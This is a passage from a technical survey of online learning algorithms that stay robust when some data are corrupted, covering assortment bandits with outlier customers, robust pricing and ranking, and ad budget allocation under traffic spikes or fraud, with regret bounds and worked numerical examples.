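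An algorithm built for fully adversarial data does not solve this problem either. In an ordinary bandit problem, Exp3 keeps regret, measured on the corrupted rewards, to order √(KT) at any level of corruption. Han, Wang and Chen proved in *Adversarial Combinatorial Bandits with General Non-linear Reward Functions* (2021) that assortments allow no comparable guarantee. If an adversary can change the preference weights for every customer, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of about the smaller of T and √(MT), where M is the number of assortments of k products. With 17 trillion assortments and a million customers, T is the smaller, so worst-case regret is proportional to T.

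Earlier algorithms for assortments avoid this difficulty by using the logit model, but they assume every customer follows it. Agrawal and colleagues developed UCB and Thompson sampling versions. Both show the same assortment until a customer buys nothing, then choose another. The average number of times product i sells in such a block is exactly v_i, which makes the estimates simple and unbiased.

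This rule lets outliers decide how long the shop shows an assortment. Suppose the shop has collected 100 blocks of honest data on B, whose weight is 0.5, and shows B again just as 500 outliers arrive and all buy it. The block can't end until they have left, so all 500 false purchases count towards B. They raise its estimated weight from 0.5 to more than 5, which the algorithm then caps at 1. If the shop had picked one of 100 products at random to test on each new customer, only about five of the outliers would have counted towards B, and with the same amount of honest data the estimate would have been about 0.55.

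### The algorithm for a known contamination rate

The first algorithm of Chen and colleagues requires an upper limit on ε. It keeps a list of active products and works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the start, every product is active and has an estimated weight of 1, and the margin D is also 1. In each epoch, the shop does the following:

1. For each active product, it finds the assortment with the highest estimated revenue among those that contain this product and consist of active products.
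2. It drops a product if that assortment's estimated revenue is more than 2D below the highest estimate for any assortment.
3. For each customer, it draws one of the remaining products at random and shows the assortment found for it in step 1.
4. It records whether the customer bought the drawn product or bought nothing. It ignores purchases of other products.
5. At the end of the epoch, it divides each product's recorded purchases by its recorded non-purchases. The result, capped at 1, is the new estimated weight. The shop then computes a smaller margin D and starts the counts again from zero.

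The shop can carry out step 1 without checking every assortment. To test whether an assortment containing A can earn at least α, it gives each product the score (r − α)·v. It then takes A and the k − 1 other products with the highest positive scores, and checks whether their scores add up to at least α. In the example, with α = 0.25, A scores −0.025 and C scores 0.35. The total is 0.325, which is above 0.25, so an assortment containing A can earn at least 0.25. With α = 0.30, the total is only 0.25, so no such assortment can earn 0.30. Repeatedly halving the range of α leads to the best value, 0.28.

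Both the preprint and the published version have "max" in step 5 where they need "min". As printed, the estimate is the larger of 1 and the ratio, so it is always at least 1. A product that nobody buys would then appear as popular as the model allows, and the shop would never discover the error. The surrounding text places the estimates between 0 and 1, which confirms that the formula should take the smaller value.

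### How the random draw limits the outliers

Suppose outliers make up 1% of an epoch and always buy B. The shop chooses at random which product to test on each customer, so about 1% of the customers it uses to test B are outliers. If it shows these customers B and C, about 20.8% buy B and 39.6% buy nothing, so it estimates B's weight as 0.525 instead of 0.5. If the shop instead tested 100 active products one after another in equal blocks, the outliers could fill B's whole block.

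Let e be the largest possible share of outliers in an epoch. Outliers can change the shares of purchases and non-purchases for a drawn product by at most e. The share of typical customers who buy nothing can be as low as 1/(k + 1), so the error in an estimated weight is of order k·e. An assortment's revenue depends on up to k weights, whose errors add up to a revenue error of order k²·e. This error does not depend on the number of active products, because the draw reduces the outliers and the typical customers in the same proportion.

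The margin covers this error and the random variation in the counts. For an epoch with m customers and n active products, e is the smaller of 1 and εT/m, and the margin is

D = 16k(k + 1)·(e/2 + √(e·n·ln T/m) + 2n·ln T/(3m)) + 16√(k·n·ln T/m).

With high probability, every estimated revenue is then within D of the true value. The best assortment's estimated revenue is therefore at most 2D below any other's, so the shop never drops a product in the best assortment. If a product remains, the assortment shown to test it loses at most 4D per customer. In the example, the best assortment with A earns 0.06 less than the best one overall, so the shop is sure to drop A once D is below 0.015.

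(Both versions also set D to 1 in epochs shorter than εT/(4(k + 1)), where the proof needs 4(k + 1)·εT. This slip is harmless because the formula above gives a margin greater than 1 for all the epochs in between.)

### What the algorithm guarantees

The regret bound follows from multiplying 4D by the length of each epoch and adding up the results. The outliers contribute order k²εT in each epoch, and there are about log T epochs. If ε is at most of order 1/k³, the regret for long runs, ignoring logarithms, is of

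order εk²T + √(kNT).

With 100 products, a display that holds ten, and a million customers, the first term is 100,000 and the second about 32,000 when ε is 0.1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. When ε is 1%, the first term alone is a million, which is more than the shop could lose. The guarantee therefore suits small displays or very rare outliers.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep regret below order εT + √(NT) in general when k is less than N/4. The √(NT) term was already known for shops without outliers. For the εT term, they use the same argument as Lykouris and colleagues. Two problems call for different assortments, but the same outliers fill the first εT rounds of both, so the shop cannot tell during those rounds which problem it faces. Since regret counts what typical customers would spend, the shop loses order εT in at least one of the two problems.

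The upper and lower bounds match in T, N and ε up to logarithms, but they differ by a factor of k² in the outlier term and √k in the other term. When there are no outliers, the extra √k results from the more robust design.

The published version adds bounds for problems where one assortment is clearly best. Let β be the least revenue the shop must give up to include a product from outside that assortment, which is 0.06 in the example. For small ε, the regret bound is of order εk²T·log T + k²N·log²T/β. With that β, 100 products and room for ten, this improves on the general bound only in runs of more than about 560 million customers, ignoring constants.

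In the same version, Chen and colleagues also consider regret that counts the money outliers actually spend. In an ordinary bandit problem, this change allows regret to grow with only the square root of the corruption. They conjecture that order √(NT) is possible for assortments at any ε, but a theorem later in the paper rules this out. For a fixed k, the theorem gives a lower bound of order εT unless √(MT) is smaller, which requires the number of assortments M to be small. The outliers in the proof follow a fixed rule under which all assortments but one look the same, so the shop can find the exception only by trying it.

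The theorem holds even if each customer has the same independent chance ε of being an outlier. For that milder model, the older method of showing an assortment until someone buys nothing works with wider margins. For small ε, its regret is of order εkT + √(kNT), ignoring logarithms, and the first term is smaller than the general algorithm's by a factor of k. The older method is a reasonable choice for a shop where outliers arrive at a steady rate, but not for one where they cluster, as in a holiday season.

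### When the contamination rate is unknown

The race of Lykouris and colleagues inspired the second algorithm, which does not need ε. It runs several copies of the first algorithm in parallel, called threads, each with its own assumed outlier rate: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to about √(N/T). Lower rates are unnecessary because the term √(NT) dominates the regret when there are even fewer outliers.

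In both versions, the printed formula for the number of threads is ⌊log₂√(N/T)⌋ + 1, which gives −6 for N = 100 products and T = 1,000,000 customers. Inverting the fraction to T/N agrees with the proof and gives seven threads, with a smallest rate of 1/64.

A thread with a high assumed rate is cautious. It drops products slowly and keeps showing poor ones for a long time, so the algorithm seldom uses it. The boldest thread, with the lowest rate, serves about half of the customers, the next about a quarter, and the most cautious fewer than 1% in this example. Two rules connect the threads:

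- If a cautious thread drops a product, all bolder threads drop it too. Their active lists are therefore nested, as in the race.
- Before showing an assortment from one thread, the shop checks it against the estimates of every more cautious thread. If any of these puts its revenue more than 7D below that thread's own best estimate, using that thread's margin D, the shop restarts the whole algorithm without the boldest thread.

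If every assumed rate is at least ε, a restart is very unlikely. An assortment from a bolder thread then loses at most 4D, and estimation errors in the cautious thread add at most 2D. A gap of more than 7D means that the boldest thread's assumed rate is too low and that the thread may have dropped part of the best assortment. If the check passes, the assortment is within 9D of the best one, where D is the margin of any thread whose assumed rate is high enough.

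Suppose ε is 5% in the example with seven threads. The two boldest threads assume ε is about 3.1% and 1.6%, so their margins are too small, yet together they serve about three quarters of the customers. Only the check limits their losses. In the race, by contrast, a fast layer can keep pulling a bad arm until a slower layer has enough data to drop it.

The cautious threads don't add too much regret because each one serves a share of customers inversely proportional to its assumed rate. The product of share and rate is therefore the same for every thread, and each contributes about the same amount to the outlier term. The total regret is of order εT + √(NT), multiplied by an unspecified power of k·log(NT). This is the best possible order in ε, N and T apart from logarithms, but an operator can't calculate the bound for a particular shop because the power is unknown.

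### A simulation with the outliers first

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithms against the UCB and Thompson sampling methods of Agrawal and colleagues. The shop had 100 or 300 products and could display 10 or 20 at a time. Exactly enough products to fill the display were traps, with a revenue of 1 and a weight of 0 for typical customers, who therefore never bought them. The other products had revenues and weights drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.2. The first 5% or 10% of customers were outliers, for whom the traps had a weight of 1. Each trial had between 1,000 and 20,000 customers, and the results are averages over 100 trials.

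The new algorithms' average regret per customer fell as runs grew longer and levelled off between 0.02 and 0.06. The older methods' regret was much higher and did not fall with longer runs, especially at the higher rate of outliers. The published version adds a test without outliers, in which the new algorithms did slightly worse than the older ones.

A rough calculation shows why longer runs don't help UCB. Suppose a shop with room for ten products serves 20,000 customers, including 1,000 outliers, and shows the traps to all the outliers. A block with these customers lasts 11 customers on average, so the shop collects about 91 blocks and estimates each trap's weight at about 1. Afterwards, every typical customer who sees the traps buys nothing, which adds an empty block and lowers the estimate. But the traps are so profitable that they look better than the best ordinary assortment until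 their estimated weight falls to about 0.014. That takes about 6,600 customers, a third of the run, even without UCB's optimistic margin. If the run is ten times as long and has ten times as many outliers, the recovery still takes a third of it.

The new algorithms cannot have used the epoch lengths printed in the paper. The first epoch of the known-ε version lasts for 128(k + 1)²·N·ln T customers. With 100 products, room for ten and 20,000 customers, that is about 15.3 million customers, or 767 times the length of the run. The first epoch of the unknown-ε version lasts for 64(k + 1)²·ln T customers, which is still about 77,000. With these lengths, both versions would have used their starting estimates throughout and filled all but one place on display with traps for every customer. Their average regret would have been about 0.10 to 0.13 in runs of any length.

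The tested versions must therefore have had much shorter epochs, and probably smaller margins too. Chen and colleagues say they tuned the margin of UCB for the best performance, but do not say how they set the constants of their own algorithms. The regret bound also gives no useful guarantee for the tests with outliers, because k²ε is at least 5 in all of them.

The best assortment in these tests earns roughly 0.12 to 0.15 per customer, and a random selection of ordinary products earns about 0.03 to 0.04 less. A regret of 0.02 to 0.06 is about what a shop would lose if it avoided the traps and otherwise chose at random. The simulation provides good evidence that the design recovers from a misleading start, but only weak evidence that it finds the best assortment within 20,000 customers.

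### Setting prices

A shop that sets a price faces a similar problem, but with a continuous range of options. Chen and Wang (2022), in *Robust Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning in the Presence of Outlier Customers*, make few assumptions about how demand depends on price. Demand must fall smoothly as the price rises, and revenue must be a concave function of the quantity sold, so it has a single peak. Outlier customers may appear in at most a share ε of the periods, and ε must shrink as the number of periods grows.

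If stock is unlimited, the shop can pick about T^(1/4) evenly spaced prices, or about 32 for a million periods, and run a relative of Tsallis-INF on them. Revenue falls off with roughly the square of the distance from the best price, so prices far from the peak have large gaps Δ and are easy to rule out. The sum of 1/Δ is then only of order √T, and so is the loss from using a coarse grid. An ordinary bandit bound of order √(KT) for K prices, which does not use these gaps, would give a regret of about T^(5/8), or 5,600 over a million periods. The total regret on typical demand is of order εT + √T, ignoring logarithms, and the shop does not need to know ε.

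With limited stock, the most profitable price might sell everything too early. The shop should then charge the clearance price, at which the stock is expected to last exactly until the end. Since demand falls as the price rises, Chen and Wang search for this price by repeatedly halving the range. Their search uses margins that allow for outliers, and it runs parallel threads for different values of ε. If the shop can't tell in advance whether stock is scarce, it has to find out by experiment. The customers in an experimental phase at the start could all be outliers, so the algorithm spreads its experiments at random over epochs of growing length. The regret is of the same order in all three cases, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

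Much lower regret is possible if every buyer would pay the same unknown amount and the shop sees whether each posted price leads to a sale. On clean data, the best possible regret is of order log log T. In 2025, Gupta, Guruganesh, Paes Leme and Schneider showed that an algorithm can keep regret to order C·log log T when C responses are corrupted, but that no algorithm can achieve order C + log log T. Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, obtained regret of order C + log T if the shop knows C and C + log² T if it doesn't.

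Their method is a binary search that can backtrack. Before halving a price interval, the shop posts each end as a price. The lower price should lead to a sale and the upper one should not. If either result is wrong, the shop returns to the previous, larger interval. Each step with honest responses brings the search one step closer to the right final interval, and each corrupted step takes it at most one step further away, so C corrupted responses add only order C steps.

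Once the interval is narrower than 1/T, a shop that knows C tests both ends until it has seen C + 1 consistent results, then charges the lower price from then on. A shop that does not know C keeps testing the upper price with decreasing probability, and these tests account for the extra logarithm. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds and C = 190 are about 820 for the 2025 result, 210 for a known C and 590 for an unknown C.

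*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) extends this to buyers whose valuations are a weighted sum of d known features. When C is known, its algorithm achieves regret of order Cd + d²·log T. In a simplified version, the shop divides its records into 2C + 1 sets and uses each set to estimate a range for the next buyer's valuation. It then charges the (C + 1)-th highest of the ranges' lower ends. At most C sets can contain a false record, so at least one set without false records has a lower end at or above this price, and the buyer will accept. At least one such set also has a lower end at or below the price, so the price is not far below the buyer's valuation.

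When C is unknown, the bound gains a term d·log² T and holds with high probability. Castiglioni and Stradi prove that any such guarantee must include the squared logarithm, even with a single fixed valuation. A shop with less regret than this on clean data rarely tests higher prices, so an adversary can hide a high valuation from it for a long time. Algorithms that learn fast in ordinary bandit problems have the same weakness.

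### Ranking products

Online marketplaces usually show every product and choose only the order, and sellers can hire click farms to improve their position. Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, assume that real customers look at products from the top down, click on the first acceptable one and leave, though they may give up after any position. The platform wants to rank products by their true click rates, but up to F of its T users are fake.

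A UCB ranking algorithm can fail with order log² T fake users. In the proof, there are two products and real customers look only at the top one, so the problem reduces to a bandit with two arms. The fake users follow the same three stages as the attack of Xu and colleagues. The platform then keeps the weaker product on top, so real customers never see the better one. With natural logarithms and T = 1,000,000 users, the attack uses about 760 fake users, fewer than 0.1% of the total.

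The platform cannot remove products from the ranking, so active elimination does not work here. The algorithm of Golrezaei and colleagues instead records each pair in which one product is clearly better than the other, and always ranks the better one higher. If the platform knows the number of fake users, F, the algorithm widens its confidence intervals to allow for them, and regret is of order log T + F when the gaps between click rates are treated as constants.

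If F is unknown, the algorithm uses layers like those of the race. When a slow layer's data show that one product is better than another, the faster layers use this result too. Few customers reach products far down the list, so the slower layers also use some of the faster layers' customer data to get enough information about those products. Regret is then of order F·log T. In simulations on synthetic data, this version did better than the one that is given F, which suggests that widening every interval by the full amount is often too cautious.

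In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a platform that shows a short ranked list chosen from many items. Their algorithm eliminates items separately for each position. For example, it excludes an item from third place once three others are clearly better. Like Lykouris and colleagues, they use two copies of the algorithm if the amount of corruption is known and about log T copies if it is not. They describe their work as the first on this kind of list with corrupted clicks, although Golrezaei and colleagues had studied fake users in a very similar model five years earlier.

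The guarantee of Xie and colleagues also appears to need a weaker adversary than the one they describe. Their attacker sees the list before changing the clicks, and only changes to the listed items count towards its budget. If the list includes an item that the fast copy has already excluded, the attacker can infer that the slow copy is running. It could then save its budget for those rounds, but the proof relies on the slow copy receiving only a small share of the corruption.

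## Allocating budgets when traffic spikes

In budget allocation, the platform sees which advertisers want to reach a visitor and how much each would pay before it chooses an ad. It therefore has nothing to explore, unlike a retailer choosing an assortment, who has to learn what customers want. The problem is hard because budgets are limited, and an ad shown now uses money that might be better spent on a later page view.

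The usual benchmark is the hindsight optimum, the most the platform could have earned within its budget if it had known every request in advance. Suppose that option x for request t earns f_t(x) and uses b_t(x) units of a budget B. Then

OPT = max Σ f_t(x_t), subject to Σ b_t(x_t) ≤ B.

Regret is OPT minus what the platform earned. If an adversary chooses every request, the regret of any algorithm can grow in proportion to T. Results for that case therefore use the competitive ratio, the share of OPT that an algorithm is sure to earn. (Some papers state the inverse.)

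### A forecast mixed with unforeseen requests

In the traffic-spike model of Esfandiari and colleagues, the platform forecasts a certain number of requests, each drawn independently from a known distribution. An adversary can add any number of other requests at any point, and the platform can't tell the two kinds apart. The forecast's accuracy, λ, is the share of the hindsight optimum that comes from forecast requests. It is 1 without a spike and 0 if every request is unforeseen.

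The algorithm does not need to know λ. In the simplest case, every request is worth the same to every advertiser who wants it, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the run, it plans how to allocate slightly fewer requests of each type than the forecast predicts. Among the best plans, it chooses the one that spreads spending most evenly over the advertisers.
2. When a request arrives, it checks whether the traffic it has accepted as forecast, including this request, still fits the forecast. In every unbroken stretch of that traffic, the count of each type must be close to its expected value.
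3. If the request passes the check and the plan still has a place for its type, the algorithm follows the plan.
4. Otherwise, it treats the request as part of a spike and hands it to an older algorithm called Balance. Balance works with the money the plan leaves over, and picks the interested advertiser who has used the smallest share of it.

The check needs a lot of traffic to work reliably. If the rarest type makes up 1% of requests and the tolerance is 5%, the proof requires about 9.6 million forecast requests. With 10 million, the count of that type could exceed its expected value by up to 5,000 in any stretch of requests before the algorithm detected a spike. Mistaking an unforeseen request for a forecast one does no harm, because a forecast request of the same type then goes to Balance instead.

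The competitive ratio is λ + (1 − λ)²(1 − 1/e), minus a small error. The plan earns the first term. The unforeseen requests could add a share 1 − λ of the optimum, but the plan may already have spent much of the money for them. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that at least a fraction 1 − λ of these requests' value still fits into the remaining budgets. If every budget is large compared with any single request, Balance earns at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what fits. That ratio is the best possible when all requests are adversarial.

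No algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − (1 − λ)/e^(1−λ). The table compares this limit with the guarantee.

| Share of value from forecast requests (λ) | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.5% | 64.1% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 69.7% |
| 0.8 | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| 0.9 | 90.6% | 91.0% |

The guarantee is never more than about 4.4 percentage points below the limit. But when λ is below about 0.42, it is lower than the 63.2% that Balance guarantees without a forecast, so a platform that expects very large spikes would get a better guarantee by using Balance and ignoring the forecast. For small spikes, the guarantee is barely better than that of following the plan and ignoring the spike. At λ = 0.9, for example, the plan alone earns 90% of the optimum, and no algorithm can guarantee much more.

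If requests are worth different amounts to different advertisers, the plan has to reserve more money for valuable requests outside the forecast. It therefore maximises Σ (x − e^(x−1)), where x is the share of an advertiser's budget that the plan uses. An extra unit of spending adds less to this sum as x grows, and nothing once the budget is fully used. For λ above 0.69, the ratio is at least 0.37 + 0.44λ, which is only 81% even with a perfect forecast (λ = 1).

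### Putting a price on the budget

Balseiro and colleagues avoid forecasts altogether. Their method, dual mirror descent, gives each budget an internal price that represents what a unit of it could earn later. For each request, the platform picks the option with the highest reward after subtracting the price of the budget it uses. If it can't afford that option, it does nothing. It then updates the price:

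new price = max(0, old price + η·(amount used − ρ))

Here ρ = B/T is the target spending per request, and η is a step size of order 1/√T. If the platform spends more than the target, the price rises and the platform becomes more selective. If it spends less, the price falls. (Another version multiplies the price by a factor instead of adding to it.)

Suppose an advertiser has paid for two displays over the next five page views. Each display uses one unit, so ρ is 0.4. The price starts at 0, and the step size is 0.5, which is large because the run is short.

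| Page view | Value of showing the ad | Price | Decision | Displays left | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | Show | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Skip | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Show | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Skip | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Cannot afford | 0 | 0.5 |

On the fifth page view, the price rises as if the platform had shown the ad, because the update uses the option the platform wanted. The platform earns 1.3 in total. With hindsight, it would have shown the ad on the third and fifth page views and earned 1.5, so its regret is 0.2.

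In longer runs, the price keeps the budget from running out early. Suppose no request is worth more than 1. Once the price exceeds 1/ρ = 2.5, the platform accepts only options that use less than the target of 0.4 units, so the price falls. This limits how high the price can go, which in turn limits how far spending can run ahead of target. With a million page views and the step size that gives the best regret bound, about 0.0018, the budget can run out only within about the last 4,900 page views. This holds for any sequence of requests, including one chosen by an adversary.

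Many earlier algorithms are less robust because they compute prices from the first requests and use those prices for most of the run. Balseiro and colleagues point out that an adversary could corrupt just those requests, which would be similar to the early attacks on bandit algorithms.

The method also works in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. An advertiser who values a page view at v and has a current price of μ bids v/(1 + μ), and doesn't need to know the competing bids.

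### What corrupted requests cost

If all requests are random, regret is of order √T, and no algorithm can do better in general. In the example with a million page views and ρ = 0.4, the regret bound is about 3,500, while the hindsight optimum can reach 400,000. If an adversary corrupts r requests, regret is of order max(√T, r), even if the platform does not know r.

The proof rests on the net reward n_t(μ), the most that request t can earn after paying a price μ for the budget it uses. For any fixed price,

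OPT ≤ Σ (n_t(μ) + μρ),

because a plan that stays within the budget pays at most μρT for it. While the budget lasts, the platform's own reward from request t is

(n_t(μ_t) + μ_t·ρ) − μ_t·(ρ − b_t),

where μ_t is the current price and b_t the amount used. The price update keeps the sum of the last terms to order √T for any sequence of requests, even after allowing for requests lost when the budget runs out. If the requests are random, the part in the first brackets is on average at least OPT/T at any price, so total regret is of order √T.

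When an adversary replaces a genuine request, the first part falls by at most 1, the largest possible reward, and OPT rises by at most 1. So r corrupted requests add at most 2r to the regret, or 20,000 if 1% of the million page views are corrupted.

The theorem of Balseiro and colleagues assumes independent requests, which excludes an adversary who watches the traffic and decides when to corrupt it. A footnote in their paper allows an adaptive adversary, but it applies to the model where every request is adversarial. They need independence because their proof measures how far each request's distribution lies from the average distribution over the run.

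The argument above instead compares each corrupted request with the genuine one it replaced, and also covers an adaptive adversary. The current price depends only on past requests, so it is independent of the next genuine request, whatever the adversary has done so far. The argument holds even if the adversary sees that request before deciding whether to replace it, as long as the adversary can't foresee later genuine requests.

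A more serious restriction for traffic spikes is that the platform must know the number of requests, T, to set its target spending. The theorem covers a spike that replaces ordinary requests, but breaking news usually adds requests. Balseiro and colleagues note that if an adversary chooses the number of requests, regret per request may never shrink, even when the requests themselves are random. Random variation in the number is much less harmful. If the platform sets its target using the expected number, the extra regret is at most on the order of the standard deviation, which is about 1,000 for independent arrivals with a mean of one million. The model of Esfandiari and colleagues allows any number of extra requests but requires a forecast.

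Regular daily swings need different treatment because, if counted as corruption, they would add up to a total proportional to T. For a cycle of q requests that repeats independently, Balseiro and colleagues prove regret of order √(qT) when the step size is chosen to suit q.

### Why the loss must grow in proportion

A spike can cost the platform money even if it sees every request perfectly, because it may not know what comes next. Balseiro and colleagues prove this with an example in which the budget is T/2 units. The example starts with a spike of r requests, each of which uses a full unit. The first half are worth 0.5 each, and the second half are all worth 1 or all worth 0, depending on a coin toss. The ordinary requests that follow are worth 1 each and use half a unit each.

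The ordinary requests are the best use of the budget, and serving them all leaves r/2 units for the spike. A unit spent on the first half of the spike earns 0.5, and a unit saved for the second half also earns 0.5 on average. The platform therefore expects to earn r/4 from the spike however it divides these units between the two halves. With hindsight, it would wait for the second half only when those requests are valuable, and would earn 3r/8 on average. The expected loss is r/8, or 1,250 for a spike of 10,000 requests.

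If the spike fills the whole run, the expected loss is T/8 even though the distribution of requests changes only once. A bandit learner can adapt to a single change by learning the new reward rates, but a platform has no way to get back budget it has already spent. Balseiro and colleagues therefore reject measures of corruption that add up the changes from one request to the next.

When every request is adversarial, dual mirror descent still guarantees a fixed share of the hindsight optimum, minus a loss of order √T. The share is ρ divided by the most that one request can use, capped at 1. In the example with two displays for every five page views, the share is 40%. An advertiser whose budget covers only one page view in a hundred is guaranteed 1%. No algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general.

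Balance's 63% guarantee does not depend on ρ, but it holds only when every budget is large compared with any single request and each request earns exactly what it takes from the advertiser's budget. For that case, Mirrokni and colleagues proved in 2012 that no algorithm can guarantee such a constant share and also have regret per request that vanishes on random data. A platform must therefore choose between near-optimal results on ordinary days and a strong guarantee for the worst days.

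### Benchmarks with and without the corrupted requests

The results so far count corrupted requests in the hindsight optimum, which is appropriate for a surge of real visitors but not for fraud. Suppose the third page view in the worked example, valued at 0.9, came from a bot. The best two of the four genuine page views are worth 1.0 together. The platform earned 0.4 from genuine visitors, so its regret is 0.6, instead of 0.2 when the bot's page view is counted.

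If each request is worth at most 1, removing r bots lowers the hindsight optimum and the platform's earnings by at most r each. Regret therefore changes by at most r, and the guarantee of order max(√T, r) holds whether or not the bots' requests count. The lower bound of r/8 does depend on whether they count, because if they don't, a platform that skips them all loses nothing in that example.

The benchmark matters more when a single request can be worth as much as all the others. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best one. Under the classic rule, the employer rejects the first 37% and then accepts the first candidate who is better than everyone before. This rule fails if the first 37% include one fake candidate who looks better than all the real ones, because no later candidate will beat the fake.

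In *Robust Secretary and Prophet Algorithms for Packing Integer Programs*, Argue, Gupta and colleagues (2021) study a version of the problem in which genuine items arrive at random times and an adversary chooses the value and arrival time of the rest. The benchmark is the best selection of genuine items, sometimes without the most valuable one. They report that Bradac and colleagues found cases where no algorithm can compete with the full genuine optimum without further information. When the budgets are large enough, an algorithm can compete with it given only a very rough estimate of its value, within a factor polynomial in n.

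For choosing a single item, the algorithm of Argue and colleagues uses the adversary's fakes as information. A high-valued fake that spoils one run of the classic rule also gives an upper limit for what comes later. The algorithm divides time into intervals and takes the values seen in the first quarter as candidate thresholds. In each later interval, it uses the median of the remaining candidates as the threshold. If an item exceeds the threshold, the algorithm picks it and discards the lower candidates; if none does, it discards the higher ones. Each interval halves the list, so about log n intervals are enough. The algorithm then keeps one of its picks at random, and with probability of order 1/log n, this item is worth at least as much as the second-best genuine one.

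If there are several budgets, their algorithm sets prices much as dual mirror descent does. It also has to learn the overall scale of the prices, which a few fake items early on could distort. It therefore splits the run into intervals and treats each possible scale as an expert, giving more weight to those that would have earned more. When the value is spread over many items and a rough estimate is available, the algorithm earns about 1 − a of the genuine optimum, where a is the share of adversarial items, so the loss again grows in proportion to the corruption.

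In 2020, Kesselheim and Molinaro came closer to the traffic-spike setting by studying a single budget and an adversary whose items arrive in bursts. According to Argue and colleagues, with a budget large enough for B items, Kesselheim and Molinaro's method loses only about 1/√B of the genuine optimum if each burst contains at most about √B items and bursts make up at most about 1/√B of all items. For B = 10,000, each burst could contain up to about 100 items, bursts could make up about 1% of all items, and the loss would be about 1%. Balseiro and colleagues object that the method is more complex than theirs and requires knowing the length of the bursts.

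These benchmarks exclude the adversary's items from the optimum, but in Argue and colleagues' results the algorithm still gets credit for any it picks. An employer who hires the fake candidate would count as successful. The guarantees therefore apply to unusual items that are worth what they appear to be, but not to fraudulent ones.

An adversary that can only raise values can still do harm. If the distribution of each item's value is known, a standard rule accepts the first item above a fixed threshold. The adversary can raise a poor early item just above that threshold, so the rule accepts it and misses a much better one later. Argue and colleagues give an algorithm for this case too, which earns a constant fraction of the original optimum if the budgets are large enough.

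### Markets in which buyers set their own bids

In the models above, one platform makes all the decisions. *Robustness of Online Proportional Response in Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead studies N buyers who bid for M items that the market restocks every period. Each buyer spends the same amount per period, so no budget runs out early. A buyer scores each item by multiplying its current value to them by the share of it they received last period, then divides the money in proportion to the scores. For example, a buyer who received half of item A and a fifth of item B, and now values them at 0.6 and 0.5, gives them scores of 0.3 and 0.1 and so spends three quarters of the money on A. The market then gives each buyer a share of each item equal to their share of the bids on it.

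Yang and colleagues measure fairness by how far the market falls short of an equilibrium that maximises the product of the buyers' utilities, weighted by budget. If D is the total distance of the periods' distributions from their average, this fairness regret is at most 2D + log(MN). On random data, the regret doesn't grow with the length of the run.

The guarantee for an individual buyer is much more sensitive to corruption. Its bound is proportional to √(4D + 2·log(MN))·√T. With ten buyers, ten items and a million periods, 100 corrupted periods can raise D to about 200 and make the bound more than nine times as large. The market as a whole may therefore stay close to a fair outcome while the guarantee for each buyer becomes weak. The theorem assumes independent periods, so it doesn't cover an adversary who reacts to earlier bids.

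### When the sample behind a forecast is corrupted

Esfandiari and colleagues assume that the forecast is correct and that only the live traffic contains surprises. In practice, a forecast comes from old records, which may contain false entries. In *Online Algorithms with a Sample*, Hebbar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that receive in advance a random share p of the input, in which an adversary has changed r entries. The rest of the input may arrive in any order.

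One of their problems is set cover, in which customers arrive one by one and a firm must open depots to serve them all as cheaply as possible. With m possible depots, n customers and a clean sample of a fraction p of the customers, the firm's cost is at most of order log(1/p)·log m + log n times the lowest possible cost. With r corrupted entries, log(1/p) becomes log(r/p), which is the best possible for an efficient algorithm. An adversary who can replace r entries can hide a group of about r/p customers, because only about r of them appear in the sample. With a 1% sample and 50 false entries, it can hide about 5,000 customers, but the logarithm rises only from 4.6 to 8.5.

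The algorithm uses the sample to choose an initial set of depots within a spending cap. It then runs a method designed for adversarial input on customers these depots don't serve, again with a cap, and opens the cheapest suitable depot for anyone still unserved. The proof puts the sample in random order and uses only the entries before the first false one, whose position the algorithm doesn't need to know. These entries make up roughly 1/r of the sample and are nearly as informative as a clean random sample of that size.

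Hebbar and colleagues prove similar bounds for placing facilities and building networks. In all these problems, the aim is to serve everyone at the lowest cost, so the bounds do not apply directly to spending an advertiser's limited budget.

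## Choosing, tuning and testing an algorithm

Most of the bounds so far leave out constants, but over a million page views the best choice of algorithm can depend on them. Suppose a platform has ten ads and a horizon of T = 1,000,000. Visitors click on the best ad 30% of the time, on the runner-up 25% and on each of the other eight 10%. The smallest gap is 0.05, and the sum of 1/Δ over the worse ads is 60. Showing all ten ads equally often would lose 165,000 clicks, and always showing one of the weakest would lose 200,000.

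### What the algorithms guarantee with their constants

The table gives the most clicks each algorithm can lose, measured in true rewards, with δ = 0.01. "None" means the guarantee exceeds 200,000.

| Algorithm | C = 0 | C = 200 | C = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals, C known | 20,600 | 33,200 | 165,000 |
| Layered race | 85,000 | None | None |
| BARBAR, run with its printed constants | 165,000 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
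| Tsallis-INF, standard estimates | 4,100 | 4,900 | 52,700 |
| Tsallis-INF, less noisy estimates | 4,900 | 5,700 | 47,700 |

With widened intervals and C = 200, the learner may need to show the runner-up 168,000 times before dropping it, and each of the weakest ads 15,500 times. With C = 20,000, it could need to show even the weakest ads 463,000 times each. An even rotation shows each ad only 100,000 times, so the learner may never drop any.

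For the race of Lykouris and colleagues, the figure for clean data adds up the losses of all the layers. With C = 200, the first layer the proof relies on is layer 8, which handles about 3,900 of the million page views but may need 110,000 to rule out the weakest ads.

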